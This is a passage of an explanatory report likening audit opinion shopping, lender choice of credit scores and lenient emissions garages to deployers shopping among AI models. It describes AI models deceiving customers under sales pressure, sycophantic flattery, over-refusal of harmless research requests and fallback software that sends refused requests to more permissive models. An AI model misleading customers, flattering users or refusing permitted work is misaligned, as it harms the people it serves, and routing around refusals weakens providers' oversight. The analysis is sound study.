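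The timing of the dismissals also makes an innocent explanation less likely for the group as a whole. The typical shopping dismissal came 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for other dismissals. Closer to year-end, a company can better predict its auditor's opinion, and the replacement has less time to find problems. A late change could also mean the company spent longer searching for a compliant auditor.

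The other finding is that audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditing, approved 38% of the shopping dismissals and 65% of the other dismissals. When a committee disapproved of a shopping dismissal, its independent members were more likely to leave afterwards. These directors knew far more about each case than a researcher using public filings could, so their reluctance to approve is strong evidence that something was wrong with many of these dismissals.

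### What happened to distressed companies that shopped

Avoiding a warning harms investors only if the warning would have been right. Chung, Sonu and colleagues therefore followed distressed US companies after they had shopped for an opinion, in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality* (2019). The sample covered about 3,560 companies that had made a loss or spent more cash than their operations brought in, according to the American Accounting Association's summary of the research, *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019).

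By the study's measure, 57% of the companies shopped. Of those, 16% received going-concern opinions, against 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that later filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers.

The 57% figure probably includes companies that weren't deliberately shopping. Chung and colleagues treated a company as a shopper if its choice to stay or switch was the one that favoured a clean opinion. With only two choices, a company that gave the matter no thought would often make the favourable one by chance. The gap between 16% and 28% may also exaggerate the benefit of shopping. If incumbent auditors are milder after a clean year, as in Lennox's data, many of the "shoppers" that stayed will be companies that already had a clean opinion and were likely to get another.

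Companies that shopped by switching auditors had more missed failures (clean opinions followed by bankruptcy) and more restatements (corrections to published accounts). Those that shopped by keeping their auditor showed little sign of either. So the harm seems to come mainly from recruiting a new auditor.

Chung and colleagues suggest that a threat of dismissal is more effective against a new auditor, who has spent money learning about the client and needs to keep the client long enough to recover the cost. Companies that shopped by switching auditors tended to choose ones outside the four largest firms, and those auditors had less reputation to lose. Offices that accepted many such clients also did poorer audits for their other clients.

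A new auditor can also miss a coming failure without giving in to pressure. *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, an early paper by Lennox on British companies, argues that switching makes audit reports less accurate because the new auditor knows the company less well than the old one did.

In a 2014 working paper, Choi and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this kind of switch. A company may be "switching for a different view" because it honestly thinks its auditor is too strict, or it may want an auditor who will yield to pressure. This is close to the distinction between shopping and catering in credit ratings. An auditor who yields on the opinion will probably yield on other things, so the rest of the accounts should get worse too.

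Choi and colleagues found that after companies switched auditors to avoid a going-concern opinion, their reported profits depended more on discretionary accounting adjustments, and they restated their accounts more often. They also paid their new auditors more. The higher fees might reward leniency, but an auditor would also charge more for a riskier client, so the fees are weaker evidence of leniency than the accounts are.

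Managers may want a compliant auditor for reasons other than the opinion. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors* looked at accounting estimates, such as how long a machine will last, which affect reported profit. After switching auditors, companies more often changed these estimates in ways that raised profit, and by larger amounts. The companies that did so were more likely to later correct their earnings downwards, and their shares performed worse. They also received fewer going-concern opinions, because their reported earnings looked healthier, so they would have appeared to be improving in a study that counted only opinions.

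### Shopping where auditors compete

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, requires the auditors of many companies to give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts, as well as on the accounts themselves. If an auditor finds a "material weakness", a flaw that could let a significant error through, it must issue an adverse opinion on the controls. The auditor reports a lesser flaw, called a "significant deficiency", only to management and the audit committee. Honest auditors can disagree about whether a flaw is a material weakness, and investors have little chance of discovering the flaw themselves.

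*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) applied Lennox's test to internal control opinions, using 11,361 annual observations from 2005 to 2011 on companies that began each year with one of the four largest auditors. Companies would have received more adverse opinions if they had kept the auditors they dismissed and dismissed the ones they kept. As in Lennox's data, the signs of shopping were strongest when companies dismissed their auditors late in the year.

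Most of the shopping took place in cities where auditors competed closely. Newton and colleagues measured competition in three ways, including how close the nearest rival's market share was to the incumbent's. Using their main measure of shopping, they found it only in the more competitive half of the markets, whichever way they measured competition. Using a second version of the measure, they found some shopping in the less competitive half too. The evidence was weaker among companies that moved from one of the four largest auditors to another, which suggests that the more lenient opinions came mostly from smaller auditors.

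This fits what Becker and Milbourn found in corporate bond ratings. But places with more competition between auditors also differ in many other ways, and Newton and colleagues had no event like Fitch's arrival to help isolate the effect of competition. The safer conclusion is that shopping is easier where a client has other auditors to choose from.

Newton and colleagues found no shopping for going-concern opinions after Sarbanes-Oxley, which contradicts Chung and colleagues. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *The Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Clients' Audit Opinion Shopping Behavior* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) found less shopping in 2004 and 2005 than in 2001. According to the American Accounting Association summary, shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its earlier level.

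The choice of companies to study probably matters more. Fewer than 1% of the observations in Newton and colleagues' sample involved a going-concern opinion, because clients of the largest auditors are mostly healthy. *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) examined distressed US companies with auditors of every size from 2004 to 2015. It found that some companies shopped successfully after a going-concern opinion, more often when they moved to a smaller auditor. A study of only well-known suppliers and healthy customers could easily miss such shopping.

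### Changing the partner and keeping the firm

A company can change who audits its accounts without changing audit firms. Each audit has a lead partner, and a client can press the firm to appoint a different one. Clients can also press for the removal of other staff. In the United States, Enron got its auditor, Arthur Andersen, to remove a specialist, Carl Bass, from its account after he had questioned some of its accounting.

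In China the responsible partners sign the audit report, so researchers can see when they change. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) used 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 and excluded changes required by rotation rules. It found that companies succeeded in shopping among partners of the same audit firm. When a company's opinion improved after a change, the new partner had a stronger record of issuing clean opinions than the old one. The companies that succeeded also had lower-quality earnings.

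Companies were more likely to succeed when they were economically important to the audit firm, and less likely when the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. The first finding resembles the situation of the rating agencies, which got most of their structured-finance work from a few large banks.

Chen and colleagues chose China partly because investor protection was weak and audit quality varied a lot between partners, so their result may not hold in other countries. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found that companies in Spain shopped successfully by changing audit firm but not by changing partner. If a firm holds all its partners to the same standard, a client gains little by asking for a different partner. Likewise, a deployer should gain little by switching between an AI provider's models if they are all held to the same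 standard, but it can shop without leaving the provider if one model is more lenient than the rest.

### When the old auditor was too cautious

Auditors can err by giving a clean opinion to a company that then fails, or by warning about a company that survives. The second error, a false alarm, can damage a company that would otherwise have been fine, because lenders and investors may withdraw. A company that expects a false alarm has a legitimate reason to look for another auditor.

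Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found evidence that some US companies shop successfully for a clean opinion by moving from one office of an audit firm to another office of the same firm. By Lennox's test, these companies avoided going-concern opinions through the move. A later revision of the paper extended the data to 2017.

But they don't look like companies with something to hide. Success was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy. The successful shoppers tended to choose offices that had raised few false alarms, and their later earnings were of higher quality than those of unsuccessful shoppers. An earlier version, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, found the effect stronger for moves to larger offices and to offices that specialised in the client's industry. Chen, Francis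 and Hou conclude that most of these companies were looking for a better-informed auditor.

Companies at low risk of bankruptcy might have reported better earnings wherever they were audited, so this result may not be due to the switch. Both offices also belong to one firm, so they share a reputation, and the firm can overrule an office that gets too lenient. There is no such check when a distressed company leaves a large auditor for a small one, and Chung and colleagues found more missed failures in that setting. The two studies are compatible if the result of a switch depends on where the company moves its audit.

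A stricter auditor is not always more accurate. *There's No Place Like Home* describes auditors who were more likely to issue going-concern opinions. They raised more false alarms but missed no fewer failures. Investors would lose no accuracy if a company left an auditor like that.

### Is a switch a sign of misconduct?

On these figures, it would usually be wrong to treat a change of auditor as misconduct. Even on Lennox's generous count, 83% of US dismissals did not improve the company's chance of a clean opinion. Looking only at changes of auditor would also miss every company that shopped for a clean opinion by keeping the auditor it had.

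A late change of auditor is more suspicious, but not conclusive. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork* found that companies that changed auditor during the annual audit were more likely than other switchers to receive a going-concern opinion from the new one. Many late switchers therefore didn't escape the warning. This doesn't show that their shopping failed, since these companies were riskier to begin with and their old auditors might have warned about even more of them.

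Later outcomes are better evidence. If companies that switched fail more often after clean opinions, or keep having to correct their accounts, their new auditors were probably too lenient. If the companies given clean opinions survive and their accounts improve, the old auditors were probably too cautious. Both error rates matter, because a lenient auditor will always raise fewer false alarms and a strict one will usually miss fewer failures. This test takes some years and works only for groups of companies, because a single company's survival after a clean opinion might reflect the auditor's good judgment or good luck.

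A deployer that abandons an AI model after a string of refusals or low valuations poses the same problem. Lennox had to estimate what the rejected auditor would have concluded, but an investigator can run the same cases through the old model if it is still available and the deployer kept its inputs. The investigator could run each case several times if the old model's answers vary, then compare them with the replacement's answers to see how much the deployer gained by switching. To find out whether the old model had been too cautious, the investigator would still need to know which answers were right.

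## How much do AI models differ, and how easily can a deployer switch?

A deployer of AI models can send the same request to several of them and read the answers, whereas a company that wants a friendlier audit has to guess what another auditor would conclude. Whether the deployer gains anything depends on how much the answers differ.

### Refusals

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sent 141 biology research requests to 19 models in May 2026. The requests form 47 sets of three, and within a set the task stays the same while the protein changes. In one set, the model has to plan how to design a molecule that binds tightly to a target. The target is first an ordinary human protein, then a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates as a dangerous agent. Every model received each request five times, with the same short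 instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. Other companies' models classified the answers, counting deflections as refusals.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6%. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the models. Its last column covers a separate set of 15 requests with an openly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose.

| Model | Harmless proteins | Most dangerous proteins | All 141 requests | Openly harmful requests |
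|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

A deployer needs only one model that complies, and nine of the 19 refused less than 5% of the time. It may be able to stay with its provider and use a smaller or older model. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 21% of the time, against 66% for GPT-5.5. On harmless proteins, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 refused less than half as often as Opus 4.7.

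A high refusal rate is not evidence of good judgement. Weidener and colleagues measure judgement by subtracting a model's refusal rate on harmless proteins from its rate on the most dangerous ones. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, so it scores only 4 out of 100. Grok 4.20 has the best score, 79, although six models refused more often. Opus 4.5 already refused every request about the most dangerous proteins. The stricter Opus 4.7 mostly added refusals of harmless requests, and it scores 23, compared with 67 for Opus 4.5.

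This measure counts every refusal in the dangerous group as correct, which is debatable because those requests describe legitimate research. A scientist developing an antidote to a toxin would want an answer. The openly harmful requests are a fairer test of whether a model has any limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of them, so its low overall rate reflects a high threshold for refusing. Three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, refused only about 1%. Counting refusals also misses partial help. On the most dangerous proteins, Gemini gave a hedged or incomplete answer 64% of the time, which some deployers would find good enough.

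*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compares two kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance is the share of toxic prompts that it answers unsafely. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so models that refused fewer harmless prompts did not tend to answer more toxic prompts unsafely.

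Models that refuse fewer harmless prompts do not always answer more toxic prompts unsafely. On one set of prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both counts, refusing 0.8% of the harmless prompts and answering 0.2% of the toxic ones unsafely, while Airavata-7B did badly on both (41% and 12%). Some pairs of models did show a trade-off. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless prompts and answered 0.3% of the toxic ones unsafely, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and answered 30% unsafely. A deployer that switches to a model with fewer refusals may therefore not be switching to a more dangerous one, and the switch alone is poor evidence of its motive.

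Most of these models are small or old. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that their two judge models agreed closely about over-refusal but often disagreed about which answers were unsafe, so the harmful-compliance figures are less reliable than the over-refusal figures. Refusal habits were fairly stable within a family of models from one generation to the next, which would help a deployer who wants a consistently permissive supplier. But the jump between Opus 4.5 and 4.7 suggests that relying on this stability would be risky.

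Some of the variation comes from how a deployer reaches a model. Nearly all of the Claude refusals in the biology test cited safety policy, which fits a filter applying a few standard templates better than case-by-case reasoning. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2025, through both the public chat websites and the developer interfaces. By one judge's count, both websites moderated 18% of responses, while the developer interfaces moderated 13% for ChatGPT and 9% for Gemini. Moderation therefore appears to be lighter on the developer interfaces, which deployers normally use, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the judges agreed poorly about what counted as moderation.

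The deployer's own standing instructions can also affect how often a model refuses. In a small follow-up test, Weidener and colleagues reworded the instructions for five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by less than 7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 27 to 87. A published refusal rate describes a model under one set of instructions, so a deployer that uses different ones has to run its own tests.

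### Honesty under sales pressure

The lender that wants its chat assistant to hide a cheaper loan is shopping for a model that will mislead customers. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested eight models in similar situations. Its 32 scenarios cover health supplements, investments, contracts, travel and consumer goods. In each one, a model sells products, and the more profitable products are more likely to harm the customer. The model's instructions list the profit on each product.

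Each scenario has five versions, making 160 in all. The first sets no commercial goal, and the second asks the model to help customers find suitable products. The pressure then rises until the fifth version, which makes revenue the only measure of success and forbids caveats that might make a customer hesitate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 (the model protected the customer) to 10 (the model fully carried out the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden count a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure, in which the model actively harmed or deceived the customer.

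| Model | Severe failures at the strongest pressure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% |

In one conversation, Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from consulting a doctor. Five of the eight models behaved worse in scenarios with greater potential harm, and the other three showed no clear change.

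The model with the best result was also the judge, so its scoring could be biased. Petrova and Burden compared its scores with those of other judge models and human readers. The human scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84, and the judge's remaining bias towards its own family was 0.01 points on the ten-point scale. Favouritism in scoring is therefore unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 41%. It is harder to rule out that the Claude model playing the customer pressed in ways that another Claude model handles well.

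The customers were simulated, all the conversations were in English, and few businesses would write instructions as blunt as those in the fifth version. When the instructions included no commercial goal, the average score was 1.08, barely above the minimum. But some severe failures occurred even with mild instructions. In the second version, Grok coached a health influencer to promote a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin.

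A model's strictness on biology seems to be a poor predictor of its honesty with customers, so a deployer would have to shop separately for leniency in each. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating dangerous from harmless proteins, while the earlier Grok 4.1 misled customers most often. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost nothing in the biology test but had fewer severe sales failures than five of the other models.

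A deployer could also end up with a dishonest model without looking for one. If the company tries several models on real customers and keeps the one that sells the most, it may be selecting for misleading sales talk that none of its staff have read. Petrova and Burden did not test whether the misleading models would have sold more, so this is only a plausible risk.

### Verdicts on documents and data

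Models that give similar answers to a simple question can still differ on a more detailed task. Carvão and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok about a Biden-era rule that governed which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. All three described it as a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity, compliance and audit requirements, while Grok still described it mainly as an export control.

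This was part of a larger comparison in which the models divided weight among five policy aims, such as civil rights and economic resilience. The comparison began with 91 policies, and the pattern held in 883 further documents. Grok put more than 70% of its weight on a single aim per bill, and ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise several. An agency that wanted a rule to look narrow could therefore find a model to support that reading. Carvão and colleagues give no example of an agency doing so, and they warn that updates could narrow or widen the differences.

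In research, the choice of model can reverse a conclusion. In the text-labelling tasks that Baumann and colleagues repeated, at least one set-up produced a false effect in 94.4% of the cases where no real effect existed, and at least one gave the correct answer in 99.2% of them. The two percentages must overlap, so in at least 93.6% of these cases a researcher could have reached either conclusion by choosing the set-up. The same reasoning gives at least 94.3% for cases where an effect was real.

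### Choosing between two credit scores

Mortgage lenders across the US are now making a similar choice, though between statistical models rather than chatbots. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, base part of a loan's price on the borrower's credit score. The score is a number from 300 to 850 that estimates how reliably a person repays debts. For decades the standard score was Classic FICO.

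A 2018 law required the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for approving newer scoring models. In July 2025 the agency announced that lenders could choose among approved scores, and said this would help lenders and consumers benefit from competition. The first alternative was VantageScore 4.0, from a company that the three main US credit bureaus created.

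A pilot with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and in September the regulator opened VantageScore to every lender that sells to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That month, 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore, according to Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*. Until 1 October, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing a loan, but both scores now use the same price table with no deduction. The regulator has set a target of September 2028 for opening a third model, FICO 10T, to all these lenders, according to Once (2026), in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*.

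FICO and VantageScore can give the same person widely different scores. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers, possibly thousands, with gaps such as 642 on FICO and 708 on VantageScore. With a gap that size, using the higher score can save a borrower thousands of dollars. For others, including some with extensive credit histories, VantageScore is lower.

Milliman's *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting* (2025) used data on more than 45 million mortgages from 2013 to 2023 to estimate what happens when lenders can choose which model's score to use for each loan. Among borrowers with the same reported score, default rates would be about 30% higher on average than if lenders had no choice. As with house valuations, the bias comes from picking the higher figure, because the borrowers reported at 700 will include people whom the other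 model scored well below 700. In a 2026 follow-up, Milliman said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would need to charge more to compensate, which would raise mortgage rates.

FICO's *Statement on FHFA's Interim Lender Choice Policy* makes much the same objection. VantageScore's *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* replies that competition "does not change the underlying risk of the mortgage borrower". Both companies have sales at stake. VantageScore is right about the borrower, but an investor who relies on the score can't observe that risk directly, and letting lenders choose the score changes what it means. But Milliman's figure is a projection from old loans. Defaults on loans made under the new rules will take years to appear, and they will depend on how often lenders pick the higher score.

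Lenders have already adopted different policies. Rocket Mortgage plans to make VantageScore its preferred model for eligible loans that it offers directly to borrowers, which is closer to choosing a model once than to choosing one for each loan. Pennymac, which also buys loans from other lenders, requires both scores for every borrower when one of those loans uses VantageScore, so at least Pennymac can see the score that was rejected.

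### Software that switches automatically

Fallback software switches between language models automatically, whereas a mortgage lender still has to decide which score to use. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes how this works on a service that offers many providers' models. The customer lists models in order of preference. If the first is unavailable or overloaded, or refuses on content-moderation grounds, the service tries the next. The customer pays for the model that answers, and the response includes that model's name.

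LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* documents similar software that companies can place between their own products and the providers. The software has a separate setting for content-policy rejections, which can send a rejected request to another provider's model. It also records which model the deployer originally requested and how many fallbacks it attempted, so an investigator with access to those records could see that a switch had occurred.

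These products handle a refusal much as they handle an outage. This is reasonable, because businesses need their services to keep running and filters sometimes block harmless requests. But if every refusal sends the request to another model, a chain of models can't refuse more often than its most permissive member. In practice it may refuse somewhat more often, because software that looks for errors may miss a refusal returned as a normal text response.

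Anthropic offers a more limited kind of fallback among its own models. Its newer models include filters that can decline requests in areas such as hacking and biology, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says harmless work can trigger them. A deployer can have declined requests sent automatically to another Claude model, but only one that Anthropic permits. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its capability, so a weaker model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one declines. For some categories, Anthropic recommends no fallback.

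The deployer can see which model answered, and so can outside testers who run the models themselves. *Fallbacks*, the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains how the software logs each handover from one model to another. Without such a log, a tester could attribute one model's answer to another.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those on biology, even when the model has produced no output. It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only in categories where its filters rarely make mistakes. Rating agencies before the financial crisis did nearly the opposite by letting issuers reject an unwelcome rating cheaply. Charging for refusals makes repeated attempts more expensive, but a deployer can avoid the charge by going to another provider first.

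### What still ties deployers down

Large companies now commonly use several models. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of respondents in a survey of chief information officers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were testing or already using models from at least three families, compared with 68% the year before. In a 2026 survey by the software company Zapier, 44% of companies used several AI vendors at once to spread risk. The first figure includes models that companies were only testing, which may explain part of the difference.

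Many companies have also changed models. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, reports that 55% of chief information officers had switched at least once. Yet according to the website Rallies, 71% of the 1,000 senior executives in an IBM survey said changing their main AI vendor was difficult, and 68% struggled with rules about where their data could be held. All four surveys come from companies that invest in AI or sell products to its users, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

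Several things make it hard to replace a main vendor. Deployers have to test the new model with their own instructions, and may have to renegotiate contracts and rebuild connections to their other software. Even during an automatic switch, according to LiteLLM, a model from another provider can't read the encrypted reasoning that the first model produced earlier in the conversation, so it has to reason from scratch. Deployers that must keep data in Europe can use only models hosted there.

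Shopping for outputs usually takes much less work than replacing a vendor. A deployer can keep its main model, along with its existing tests and contracts, and add a second one only for the requests that the first refuses. A lender that wants five house valuations needs five accounts but very little integration, because each answer is a single number. Data rules still apply, since every added provider receives the borrower's information, but most of the other obstacles are smaller. They remain large for a deployer that wants a more compliant sales assistant, because that model talks to customers all day and would need thorough testing.

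These surveys are better evidence of deployers' ability to switch than of their reasons for switching. In Dataiku's survey the main reason was cost, so the 55% doesn't measure how many companies switched to avoid refusals or unwelcome answers.

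## Do customers penalise refusals and candour?

Before the financial crisis, a rating agency could lose much of its business by offending one bank. AI providers also have millions of small customers, none of whom could take away much business alone. But a provider would still have reason to loosen its standards if many of them left when a model refused a request or told them something unwelcome. Car owners in New York State left their garages for similar reasons.

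### Cars that should have failed

New York requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to run it. In the late 2000s the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't attract drivers with a discount. Garages made far more money from repairs and servicing, which could exceed $2,200 a year for a single Jeep, and passing a car was a good way to keep that work.

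Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 to compare 11,423 garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles. One more rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, and by slightly more after they adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars failed, this meant that about one in every hundred cars that would have failed now passed. The first rival had roughly three times this effect.

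Drivers gave garages a reason to be lenient when inspecting cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages with more rivals were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

Bennett and colleagues have three good pieces of evidence that garages in areas with many competitors didn't pass more cars simply because they were better at fixing them. Some garages tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition raised pass rates only for cars built before 2001, which were easier to cheat on because the rules let them take the test with more of their computer's self-checks unfinished. It also had no effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

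New garages responded to each extra rival about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers, and about three quarters of them closed within two years. Where they had no rivals nearby, though, they were stricter than established garages.

Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Competition from rivals within two blocks can explain only a small part of that, although garages also compete with rivals further away.

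The comparison with AI is limited because garages, with their prices fixed, had little to offer except a pass. AI providers also compete on price, speed and ability, so a strict provider has other ways to keep its customers.

### How users vote on refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two AI models, and votes for one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that classified the rest with 88% accuracy. The program distinguished ethical refusals, where a model declines because a request seems unsafe or improper, from technical ones, where the model lacks the ability or information to answer.

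Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Answers that included an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of theirs, so users minded a warning much less than a refusal.

The 4% figure covers only requests that one model refused and another answered, so it probably includes many cases of over-caution. OpenAI's moderation software did not flag 70% of the requests that drew ethical refusals, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was flagged. Those refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for unflagged requests. Refusals won 15% of the time when the request concerned illegal activity, but even for those requests, users preferred the other model's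 answer more than twice as often as the refusal.

The penalty for refusing was notably smaller when a language model judged the responses. Developers often use models as judges because they are cheaper than people. A provider that relies on them may underestimate how much its refusals annoy users. Training on users' votes, by contrast, will push a provider's model to refuse less.

Arena voters are volunteers who pay nothing and rarely bear the consequences of the answer. Their votes show that refusals irritate people, but not how many of those people would switch to a competitor.

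### A softer refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether a model can refuse in a way that annoys people less. They gave 480 participants in the United States requests to make and a harmless or harmful motive for each. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a humour book or looking for material to use against a particular group. The participants rated one of five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related help, a vague general answer, or a full answer.

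Participants preferred full answers whatever their motive. The vague answer, which Zheng and colleagues call "partial compliance", came second. It reduced satisfaction and willingness to use the model again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Giving reasons for a refusal or offering related help also made it less unpopular, but the effect was smaller. Earlier user studies also generally favoured refusals with explanations and alternatives, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). In the Arena votes, too, longer ethical refusals won more often than shorter ones.

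The participants were role-playing, and people with real harmful aims might react differently. The larger problem is that partial compliance isn't candid. The answer is designed to look cooperative while omitting the useful details and any mention of a refusal, so a user may not realise that the model has left anything out.

Zheng and colleagues found that nine models seldom used partial compliance, and that the reward models developers use to score answers during training often ranked it last. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classified 3,200 responses, found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds and so put the blame on the user. Arena users disliked that type of refusal most, so on this point, at least, providers have not simply given users what they like.

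### Do people prefer models that flatter them?

A model can also displease people by answering honestly. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

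Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how people respond to such answers. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the differences in average ratings between people who got the flattering version and people who got the critical one.

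| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The 13% is a difference in average ratings on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 to 0.8 points. It doesn't mean that 13% more people came back. Nobody had to pay for the model or choose between rivals, and a stated intention after one conversation is a weak guide to what people do over several months.

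The critical model in the second experiment was also unusually harsh. It was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared flattery with condemnation. A tactful model that pointed out both sides' mistakes might have scored much closer to the flattering one. The first experiment is a fairer test of candour, because its critical reply matched the forum's verdict.

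Participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. People can't discount flattery they don't recognise. But they may object when it becomes obvious, as when a later update to GPT-4o caused a public backlash because people found it "overly sycophantic". Subtle flattery may therefore be better for business than obvious flattery.

### Training a model to win customers

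*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests what happens when a developer trains a model on an audience's approval. The study used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for election and post about the news.

In the sales setting, a model received a real product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different personality, commented on the pitches and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. In the election setting the model received a candidate's biography instead of a product description, and in the social media setting it received a news article.

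After training, the model competed with the original on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked both models' texts against the source material for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for the version that used customers' comments. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of its contests.

| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading texts before | After |
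|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign texts also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful throughout. They call the result "Moloch's Bargain", meaning that the models compete more successfully but behave worse.

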